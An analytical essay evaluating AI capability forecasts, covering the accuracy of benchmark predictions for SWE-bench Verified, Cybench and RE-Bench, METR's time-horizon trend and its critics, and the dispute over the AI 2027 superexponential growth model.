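The forecasts covered three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench, which METR created, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1, so a solution better than the expert's scores above 1.

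An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made a low-elicitation forecast from their own scaffold's results and a high-elicitation forecast that included the best public scores. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's results for eight models, which they treated as low elicitation.

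Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best results as of the end of 2025, which is close enough to the target date to score the forecasts.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was six points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. The root-mean-square error was 12 points, compared with 9.5 in the back-test, though two results are too few to show whether the method had become less accurate. The median respondent in the survey that Epoch AI analysed made almost the same errors, with forecasts of 88% and 62%, so the errors probably had more to do with how scores on the two benchmarks changed than with this method.

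A forecast should also beat the assumption that nothing will change. The Cybench forecast clearly did, because the best score at the end of 2024 was 35%. The SWE-bench Verified forecast did so only narrowly. OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score to 71.7%, and repeating that figure would have produced an error of nine points instead of six.

The RE-Bench result is harder to interpret because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Even if the model had made no progress on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, above the forecast of 0.73. However, the low-elicitation forecast was for an agent without an optimised scaffold or extra computation at answering time, and the best published result may have come from an agent with one or both. Progress was faster than forecast, but this mismatch may explain part of the gap.

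The 54% forecast for SWE-bench Verified has the same problem, because it should be compared with a result from a simple scaffold, and the 80.9% is the best score from any system. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions that GPT-5 Mini, a small model, scored 59.9% on a leaderboard where agents get only a command line, so 54% was probably too low for the frontier. But that scaffold differs from the one behind the forecast, and the choice of scaffold can change scores a lot. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026.

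### Faulty tests and familiar answers

The 80.9% score itself soon came into question. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some tests required details that were not in the problem description, such as the name of a new function, and rejected working solutions. Others checked for features that the description didn't mention.

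If models could solve none of those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, making the forecast of 87% impossible. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that the curve levels off at 100%, and their early data couldn't have shown that this was wrong. They also calculated ranges for the date when agents would reach 90%, by refitting their curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data. Every refit used the same kind of curve and the same ceiling, so the ranges account for uncertainty about the curve's parameters but not about its shape or ceiling.

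The 83.6% ceiling was not firm, though. Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, and had estimated that only 5% to 10% were faulty. It therefore doubted that faulty problems explained why scores stopped near 80%. The problems OpenAI counted as faulty make up 16% of the whole set, but OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

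OpenAI's explanation is that the models had seen some of the answers in training, since the problems come from public code that developers train models on. In one case the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the release notes that introduced it. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions.

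Faulty problems lower the score, and memorized solutions raise it. A system with 80.9% has solved about 404 problems. If 31 of those were faulty, it solved 373 of the 418 sound problems, or 89%, and if none were, it solved 97%. Both figures are above the forecast of 87%. But the system may have memorized some of the solutions, and nobody has measured how many. Removing the faulty problems would also change the earlier scores to which Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curve. The forecast was six points above the published score, but it can't really be scored as a forecast of how well agents can write software.

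OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*.

### How far ahead a short back-test reaches

Pimpale and colleagues forecast about eleven months ahead, which doesn't show whether the same method could forecast four years ahead. A back-test over one or two years can easily make a method look more accurate over four years than it is. For example, suppose models score 10% on a hypothetical benchmark today, and a forecaster expects the odds of success to double every six months when they actually double every four.

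| Distance | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Forecast late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18% | 24% | 6 | 2 months |
| 2 years | 64% | 88% | 24 | 8 months |
| 4 years | 97% | 99.8% | 3 | 16 months |

In a back-test, the forecast error is six points at six months and four times as large at two years. At four years it almost disappears, but only because the forecast and actual scores have both reached the top of the benchmark. By then the forecast is 16 months late, and this timing error is usually the one that matters to anyone preparing safeguards.

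Measured in time, the SWE-bench Verified forecast was further off than the Cybench forecast, even though it missed by fewer points. The best SWE-bench Verified score rose by six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, so the six-point miss equaled about six months of progress. Cybench scores rose by 47 points in 2025, so the 16-point miss equaled only about four months.

A short back-test can also miss the changes that matter most over a longer period. A method fitted to MATH scores from before Minerva would have had no jump to learn from, and one tested only on the following year would have looked more accurate than it was. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too conservative because it left out the extra computation that newer models such as o1 use when answering. The forecast was too low on Cybench but not on SWE-bench Verified, so the results don't show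 how much this omission mattered.

The back-test is reasonable evidence for forecasts up to about a year ahead on similar benchmarks, with errors of perhaps ten points. Longer forecasts rely mainly on the assumptions that Elo will keep rising in a straight line and that its relation to each benchmark will stay the same. A longer record would help test these assumptions, but models may reach the top of a benchmark before it has a long enough record. METR's time horizon, published a month after these forecasts, has no 100% ceiling.

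## March 2025: METR's time-horizon trend and its tests

Because the time horizon has no ceiling, Kwa and colleagues could plot GPT-2 and o3, released six years apart, on one chart and fit a single line through them. They first published the trend in March 2025, when the best model they had tested was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their current figures also include OpenAI's o3, released that April.

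### Twelve models on one line

The 170 tasks come from three sets. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds each, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97, from a METR collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. One is to write a script that converts data files (56 minutes), and another is to write a much faster version of a program that simulates trades (8 hours). The last seven are the RE-Bench problems, which count as eight hours each. Similar tasks form families, and each task's weight is one over the square root of its family's size, so a task in a family of four counts half as much as a task on its own.

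After estimating each model's horizon h from its successes and failures, Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the 12 frontier models by ordinary regression:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by b, or 207 days, which is growth of 3.4x a year. To see how much this depended on the choice of tasks, METR redrew the task families at random, then the tasks within each family, then the runs on each task, and fitted the line again. Over 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of doubling times ran from 166 to 240 days. Every repetition used the same 12 models, so the interval doesn't account for chance in which models developers released.

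The trend line fits closely, with an R² of at least 0.96 in every version METR tried. But o3 lies further above the line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), which was an early hint that growth had sped up.

### Predicting 2019 from 2023

The 66 short tasks were a late addition. Kwa and colleagues began with only the longer tasks and nine models from 2023 and 2024, and found a doubling time of about six months. Without the two models from 2023, it fell to about three months. They concluded that any extrapolation from so little data would be fragile, and wrote the short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which fail nearly all the longer ones.

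This let METR run a retrodiction, a back-test in reverse in which the forecaster fits a line to recent data, extends it into the past and compares it with older results. The line for 2023 to 2025, without the short tasks, has a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 days for the line covering the whole period with those tasks. METR treats the two as agreeing because the difference is within the margin of error.

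GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the original tasks in March 2023. Extrapolating back four years to GPT-2 gives a horizon of 0.8 seconds with the 172-day doubling time and 2.2 seconds with the 207-day one. The measured value was 2 seconds, so the 172-day estimate was off by a factor of 2.5, a small error after more than eight doublings. The people who wrote the short tasks ran no models on them while writing, which removes one way for hindsight to shape the result.

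The test was easy to pass, though. With so few models from 2023, the recent line had very wide error bars, and many long-run rates would have been consistent with it. Only three models were new to the comparison. The result is some evidence that growth before 2023 resembled growth afterwards, but it can't show that the same rate would continue after 2025.

### When a model would reach a one-month horizon

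Kwa and colleagues also extended the trend line to estimate when models would reach a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so a model with this horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. Their sensitivity analysis shows how far the estimated date moves when they change one part of the calculation at a time.

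| What they varied | How |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Redraw the tasks at random |
| Runs | Redraw each model's attempts |
| Models | Redraw the models |
| Settings of the fit | Try ten combinations of task weighting and a penalty on steep success curves |
| Human times | Multiply each task's length by its own random factor, based on the spread of people's times |
| Period | Use only the trend for 2024 and 2025 |

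The central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Extrapolating only the 2024 and 2025 trend gives an estimate of around 2027, though with low confidence.

The third version of the paper gives two different ends for the interval. The introduction gives mid-2028 to mid-2031, and the discussion gives mid-2028 to mid-2030. The discussion's range fits both the stated width of two years and a rough calculation. Going from one hour to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a doubling time of 166 days leads to July 2028, and one of 240 days leads to January 2030. Reaching that level in mid-2031 would require a doubling time of about 314 days, far outside the 95% interval.

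The date when the trend reaches a one-month horizon depends much more on the doubling time than on the level of the line. In an example that starts from o1, Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. The assumption of a constant doubling time is therefore very important, and most rows of the analysis rely on it.

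METR warns that its chart leaves out future changes in the trend and whether results on these tasks carry over to real work, which together account for most of its uncertainty. The two-year interval therefore covers mostly parameter uncertainty. Gains from training models to act as agents, which may have caused the faster growth since 2024, could continue or turn out to be one-time. Limits on computing power could slow the trend, and AI that automates AI research could speed it up.

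### The year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. If a model has horizon h₀ and the doubling time is D days, the forecast for a frontier model t days later is:

h = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

METR currently estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that figure with the paper's 207-day doubling time gives a forecast of 3 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6. Using the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024 gives 5 hours 21 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the measured horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, and Lee reports a 95% interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The first forecast was too low by a factor of 3.8 and the second by a factor of 2.2. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled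 every 97 days on average.

In between, METR had moved to a larger suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, compared with 14 before. The starting point hardly changed, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 56 minutes on the original suite. Other models' scores changed more, with GPT-5's rising from 138 minutes to 214. METR's published results on the original suite stop in November 2025, before Opus 4.6, but two earlier models allow a like-for-like test.

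| Model and suite | 207-day forecast | 143-day forecast | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 1 h 37 min | 2 h 4 min | 2 h 18 min | 1.1 to 4.7 h |
| Opus 4.5, original | 2 h 20 min | 3 h 30 min | 4 h 49 min | 1.8 to 21 h |
| Opus 4.6, new | 3 h 11 min | 5 h 21 min | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |

All six forecasts were too low, including the four on the original suite, so the change of tasks can't be the whole explanation. The 207-day forecast was too low by a factor of 1.4, then 2.1, then 3.8, and the error would grow like this if the assumed growth rate were too low. The three rows aren't independent, because they share a starting point and most of their tasks.

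These results count against the 207-day rate as a forecast for that year. Even the fastest rate in its 95% interval, a doubling every 166 days, gives Opus 4.6 only 4.2 hours, below the bottom of the measured range. The 207-day rate does give 5.4 hours, just inside the range, if the forecast starts from o3, which has a time horizon of 121 minutes on the new suite. But o3 was already well above the line, so starting there leaves part of the error uncounted.

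The results are consistent with exponential growth, because an exponential with a 143-day doubling time stays inside the range. So does one with a doubling time of about 70 days, which Kwa and colleagues had found on SWE-bench Verified and which would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of 31 hours. One measurement this imprecise can rule out slow growth, but it can't distinguish a faster exponential from a superexponential or a single jump.

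A few tasks also strongly affected the result for Opus 4.6. Much of its lead over Opus 4.5 came from four RE-Bench problems, on which it had success rates of 86% to 100%, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. All the RE-Bench problems are public, and METR found that leaving out every public task lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at problems where the goal is to write the fastest or most accurate program.

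Errors in the human times probably push the figure up as well, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high. METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks only. The second figure almost exactly matches the 143-day forecast but is still 1.7 times the 207-day one. METR warns against relying on these adjusted numbers because the method extrapolates beyond its data.

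The new suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the top of the range for Opus 4.6 is well beyond the length of any task METR tested. A commenter who appears to work at METR accepts, in a reply to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, that the model's real horizon is too long for METR to measure accurately.

In a note METR published in January 2026, before it had measured Opus 4.6, one of the paper's main authors still stood by the long-run slope and a date of 2030 for a one-month horizon. The author also reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months. At the 207-day rate, they would have grown 2.5-fold. Even if growth had returned to that rate after Opus 4.6, a trend line starting at that model's 12-hour horizon would reach one month in about April 2028, before the paper's 80% interval begins.

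### Does the method guarantee a straight line?

*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the way METR turns scores into horizons. Its author estimated each model's horizon from its overall score, the list of task lengths and a fixed slope for the success curve, ignoring which tasks the model had solved. The estimates formed roughly the same straight line on a logarithmic chart.

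A simplified example makes the objection easier to assess. Suppose the shortest task in a suite takes 1 minute and each later task takes twice as long as the one before, up to 1,024 minutes. Suppose also that a model solves every task up to some length and none beyond it. Each extra task solved then doubles the model's horizon. If the best model solves one more task every seven months, the chart shows a straight line with a seven-month doubling time.

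The spacing of the tasks guarantees part of this result, because equal gains in score become equal steps on the logarithmic chart, but it doesn't determine how often the gains come. If the best models took 14 months to solve the next task instead of seven, the line would become less steep, and if they solved two tasks in seven months, it would become steeper.

A METR employee, commenting on the post in a personal capacity, makes much the same argument. The task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' raw scores on them have risen at a fairly steady rate. That steady rise is a fact about AI progress that could have been otherwise. The employee also replaced METR's sigmoid with a cruder curve and still got an exponential trend, and another commenter got a similar trend without assuming any particular curve. The post's author then moved towards the view that the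 choice of curve doesn't matter much. The forecasts for Opus 4.6 also support the replies, because a method that guaranteed a straight line would not have produced a point nearly four times too high.

Part of the objection still holds because, as another commenter points out, converting scores to horizons makes small differences in score look dramatic. Opus 4.5 scored about 75%, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon on the original suite was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. One of the paper's authors replied that a doubled horizon need not make a model feel twice as useful, and might speed up work on long tasks by a factor of only about 1.2. An exponential trend in horizons is therefore weak evidence of exponential growth in usefulness.

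The post also makes the more practical complaint that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell. HCAST's makers had published descriptions of its tasks, and many of the tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which developers already train their models to do. Solving one or two more of them can raise a model's horizon noticeably. The author who replied agreed that the number and choice of tasks are among the measure's biggest problems.

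### Witkin's case against the tasks and the human times

In replies to readers on Transformer, which published his essay, Witkin says the graph should not change anyone's mind unless they doubted that AI was getting better at software engineering at all.

Witkin first objects that the tasks are unlike real work. A computer program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, and single mistakes rarely do lasting damage. Kwa and colleagues had rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment, and Witkin notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. But the trend depends more on how fast success rates rise than on their level, and on tasks under an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and less messy halves between January 2023 and May 2025. However, no task scored above 8 out of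 16 for messiness, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the similar trends provide little evidence about work that messy.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify in the suite, 11 have public solutions and another ten have public tasks. METR's test on private tasks answers this concern fairly well. Leaving out the public tasks generally changed horizons by only 5% to 10%, in either direction, with Opus 4.6 as the exception. If memorized answers were driving the trend, horizons should have dropped much more for other models as well.

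Witkin mainly criticizes the human times. METR found its testers mostly through its staff's professional contacts and, by his count, had about three successful attempts per task. It paid testers by the hour, so slow work often paid better despite bonuses for success and speed. On problems from METR's own code, outside testers took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR says its task lengths probably overstate the time needed by an expert who knows the background.

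Other errors may make the trend understate progress. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, and its pay scheme encouraged people to give up on a hard task and try another. On the longest tasks, more than half of the attempts often failed. The people who succeeded were probably the faster workers, so Kwa and colleagues expect that some long tasks take longer than their recorded times.

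Witkin is right that the 166-to-240-day interval leaves out errors in the human completion times. The sensitivity analysis includes them, but only as independent errors, which largely cancel across 170 tasks. Witkin expects an error that all the long tasks share, because specialists might finish them much faster than METR's testers did, with a smaller difference on short tasks. The time horizon would then be growing more slowly than it appears.

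The paper's limited evidence suggests the opposite. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who already knows the code. When METR's testers, who didn't know it, tried four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, they took an average of 33 minutes, about eight times the estimate of 4. On two tasks rated at one to four hours, they took an average of 132 minutes, close to the estimate of 120. Unfamiliarity lengthened the short tasks much more than the long ones, so using the times of people who know the code would make the trend steeper. Consistent with this, the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about half as long as on METR's own tasks. Six tasks are far too few to settle this, and Witkin could still be right about the long tasks in METR's suite.

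His claim that the graph should change nobody's mind is hard to defend for the six-year trend. The horizon grew more than 3,000-fold between GPT-2 and o3, or about 11.7 doublings, and even an 18-fold error at one end would leave more than seven doublings. If METR's times for long tasks were twice as long as they should be, but its times for short tasks were right, correcting them would remove one doubling and lengthen the doubling time from 207 days to about 226.

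The same error would matter much more over a single year. The horizon doubled only 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, so removing one doubling would lengthen the doubling time from 97 days to 134, close to the 143 days the paper found for 2024. According to the note METR published in January 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025 because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times.

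## April to December 2025: the dispute over the AI 2027 growth curve

METR's forecast of a one-month horizon assumed a constant doubling time. Within weeks, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used the same data in a forecast that gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take less time than the last.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all the coding at a leading AI company in March 2027, and superintelligent AI follows within the year. The forecast estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human engineer, using 5% of its computing power.

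When AI 2027 was published, nobody on the team had 2027 as their median. Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the story roughly followed lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. The team still saw 2027 as close to the most likely single year. Their medians were later because the probability has a long tail into later decades.

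### Extending the time horizon

The first of the forecast's two methods starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The forecasters then choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need, the current doubling time, and a growth curve.

Lifland set the required horizon at 10 years of human work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, but that this was equivalent to 10 years on METR's tasks because they are much tidier. Jurkovic set the required horizon at six weeks. Both used a doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's published figures of 7 months for the whole period and 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to slowing growth, and Jurkovic's probabilities were almost the same. In the superexponential case, each doubling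 takes 10% less time than the one before.

A rough calculation with these central values, using the forecast's 2,000-hour work year, shows how much the growth curve matters.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 6 weeks (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |

The two men's requirements for a superhuman coder differ by a factor of 80. This difference shifts the forecast date by more than two years on the exponential curve but by less than eight months on the superexponential one. If the superexponential curve is right, the date therefore depends little on how capable a superhuman coder has to be, which is otherwise one of the hardest questions in the forecast.

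The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they release. It also assumes that AI speeds up AI research. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would make progress in methods 8.5 times as fast. Because of this feedback, even the "exponential" option bends upward when plotted against calendar time. The forecasters ran the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random from their ranges to get a distribution of dates.

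### Benchmarks and gaps

The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems and estimated when AI would score 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. An S-shaped curve fitted to past top scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2, reached 1.5 in 2026. They then estimated how much more progress it would take to get from such an AI to a superhuman coder, and split that progress into seven gaps. The table gives their median estimates and those of forecasters from the company FutureSearch, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

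| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for the first gap and the cost and speed gap than for the others. The estimates for the first gap are also the closest together, while those for the gap on working without feedback differ sixfold. Lifland got his figure for that gap by guessing three ranges and asking the chatbot o3-mini to multiply them.

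| Median date of a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland's two methods gave medians 16 months apart, while the forecasters differed by about five years on the second method alone. The similar medians offer little reassurance, because the methods share several parts. For example, the largest gap in the second method is estimated by extrapolating time horizons, with the same choice of growth curves as in the first.

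### A curve that reaches infinity

The superexponential rule has an odd consequence. Suppose that the next doubling takes a time T and each later one is shorter by a fraction a. The second doubling takes T(1 − a), the third T(1 − a)², and so on. The time needed for n doublings is:

S = T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … + T(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by (1 − a) and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything on the right except T and the last term, T(1 − a)ⁿ. What remains on the left is aS, so:

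S = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T/a. With T = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, the limit is 45 months. Ten doublings take 29 months, twenty take 39.5 and forty take 44.3. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so a curve that starts in April 2025 reaches an infinite time horizon at the beginning of 2029 and has no value after that.

An infinite 80% horizon means that the AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length that people can do, not that its ability is unlimited. The model stops following the curve once the horizon reaches the required level, so it never uses the infinite part.

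The limit T/a does not depend on the starting horizon. A physicist writing as titotal made this one of the main objections in a long critique in June 2025. Even if the best AI of April 2025 could only manage tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, the month in which the curve reaches infinity would not change.

In December, Lifland and his colleagues replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They argue that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. In their example, the doubling time is 5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. An AI with a horizon of one millisecond would then need about 40 months for its next doubling and about 29 years to reach 15 minutes.

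This answers the nanosecond example well. But because the doubling time is tied to the horizon, the curve also implies particular doubling times in the past, including for GPT-2 and GPT-4.

### Running the curve backward

A simplified hindcast can check those implied times. It leaves out the effect of AI on research and uses METR's 50% horizons. Going backward, the most recent doubling took T/(1 − a), the one before it T/(1 − a)², and m doublings took:

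T × ((1 − a)⁻ᵐ − 1) / a

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's current suite. GPT-4's is 3.5 minutes, or 4.1 doublings shorter, and GPT-2's is 2 seconds, or 10.8 doublings shorter. The table shows how many months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet each curve reaches the GPT-4 and GPT-2 horizons.

| Curve | GPT-4's level | GPT-2's level |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential (4.5 months, 10% shorter each time) | 24 | 96 |
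| Exponential, 4.5 months | 18 | 49 |
| Exponential, 207 days | 28 | 74 |
| Actual release | 23 | 72 |

The superexponential curve does best over two years. Over six years, METR's 207-day line is close to exact, and both AI 2027 curves miss by about two years, in opposite directions. The 207-day line has an advantage in this comparison because METR fitted it to data that include GPT-2.

The superexponential curve's error also looks larger when measured in months than it does on a chart of horizons. At GPT-2's release, the curve gives a horizon of 6.6 seconds, 3.3 times the measured value of 2 seconds. METR's own retrodiction from recent models had been off by a factor of 2.5. The 4.5-month exponential gives 0.05 seconds, which is too low by a factor of nearly 40.

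The two-year result is also fragile. On the original suite, the only one available in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes and GPT-4 scored 5.4 minutes. From these scores, the superexponential curve puts GPT-4's level 19 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and the 207-day exponential puts it 23 months before, so the exponential is more accurate over both periods.

METR's change of tasks is enough to determine whether growth appears to accelerate across GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the original suite, horizons doubled every 6.7 months on average between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and every 6.9 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which shows no acceleration. With the current figures for the two later models, the averages are 7.3 and 5.7 months. On a superexponential curve drawn through these updated points, each doubling takes only 4% or 5% less time than the one before, and the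 curve reaches infinity around 2034 instead of 2029.

### titotal's hindcast and the bug behind it

titotal ran a fuller hindcast that included the effect of AI on research, using Jurkovic's central values. The exponential option fitted METR's record fairly well and the superexponential option fitted it badly. The forecasters repeated the exercise with Lifland's values and got much the same picture.

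Their explanation was a bug. The model starts with AI making progress in methods 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and ends with 8.5 times, and the code had to fill in the values between. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speedup, meaning the amount above 1, on a logarithmic scale. Halfway along, this gives:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead:

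√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The error made AI's help with research arrive too early, which made the median forecast about nine months earlier. In the hindcast, the faulty multiplier falls below 1 as the model runs backward, as if AI had slowed research in earlier years, so every past doubling takes too long. The superexponential curve's early doublings were already slow, so the bug moved that curve further from the record. It moved the exponential curve closer, because that curve's early doublings had been too quick.

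Fixing the bug reversed the result. The superexponential option now fitted the record much better, and the exponential option did worse on the three earliest models. The forecasters say this is largely luck, since they hadn't run a hindcast before they published, and that they would have found the mistake if they had.

The hindcast helped find the bug, but it is poor evidence for either curve because it tests the growth curve and the research speedup together, and nobody has measured how large the speedup was in the past. To check the corrected speedup multiplier, the forecasters asked six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, to guess how much each past model had sped up research. The multiplier came reasonably close to their guesses.

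titotal also found that the S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation. Each forecaster had typed in a range of dates of his own. Lifland and Jurkovic had printed those ranges under the curve, with a reason for departing from it, but they agreed that the text wasn't clear. titotal objected as well to the assumed ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic had reported that changing it made little difference, but they had tried only values well above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. The forecasters defended their choice of ceiling and conceded that the RE-Bench step had little point. They blamed it on a lack of time.

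A chart on the AI 2027 website also contained an error. It showed a superexponential curve running through METR's data, which Lifland had drawn as a simplified illustration rather than generated with the model. Each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the one before, but a separate bug gave the curve a different shape. Kokotajlo and a co-author, Scott Alexander, had meanwhile cited new METR results that fell on the curve as evidence for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to be sure. The forecasters apologised. They also argued that the mistake had understated their case, because the model's typical trajectory predicted lower horizons for 2025 than the chart did, so the new results would have exceeded it by more. That may be so, but results that exceed a forecast support faster growth in general and are weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

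By the time of the critique, Lifland had revised the model in response to another reader, Peter Johnson. In an appendix to the forecast, he lists how much each change delayed the first method's median. Assuming that research gets harder as it advances added 13 months. Making superexponential growth more likely at long horizons and less likely at short ones added five months. titotal had complained that the 10% figure had no uncertainty around it, and giving it a range added one month.

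Together, all the corrections moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters, who paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, describe revisions of this size as normal in a young field. They cite Davidson's 2040 forecast, which moved to about 2030 after others corrected its inputs. But the revision also shows how much uncertainty the published range left out. Lifland's original 80% range for the first method ended in 2039, and after the May changes it ended in 2052.

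### Whether the past should settle the shape

titotal thought that even a curve with a good hindcast would prove little, and fitted two formulas to METR's data to show it. Both have three adjustable numbers, both bend upward and both follow the points closely. One is the AI 2027 formula, which reaches an infinite horizon by 2030. The other bends more gently and gives a horizon of a few months at that date. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the record, and wrote that this part of the critique would have been at home on their own blog.

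They drew a different conclusion from it, though. They argue that if the record can't show which curve is better, forecasters have to choose by reasoning about what the time horizon measures. They give hindcasts some weight, but less for models before GPT-3.5, whose scores come from very short tasks that seem to them a different kind of test. The long hindcast depends on those models, so which curve looks better depends largely on how much weight they get.

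Lifland offers two arguments for superexponential growth. The first is that an AI much better than people at everything would succeed on tasks of any length that people can do, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues make the same point in METR's paper.

The second argument is that the skills needed to handle longer tasks change as tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Those last skills are much the same across long tasks, so an AI that improves at them should improve on many long tasks at once.

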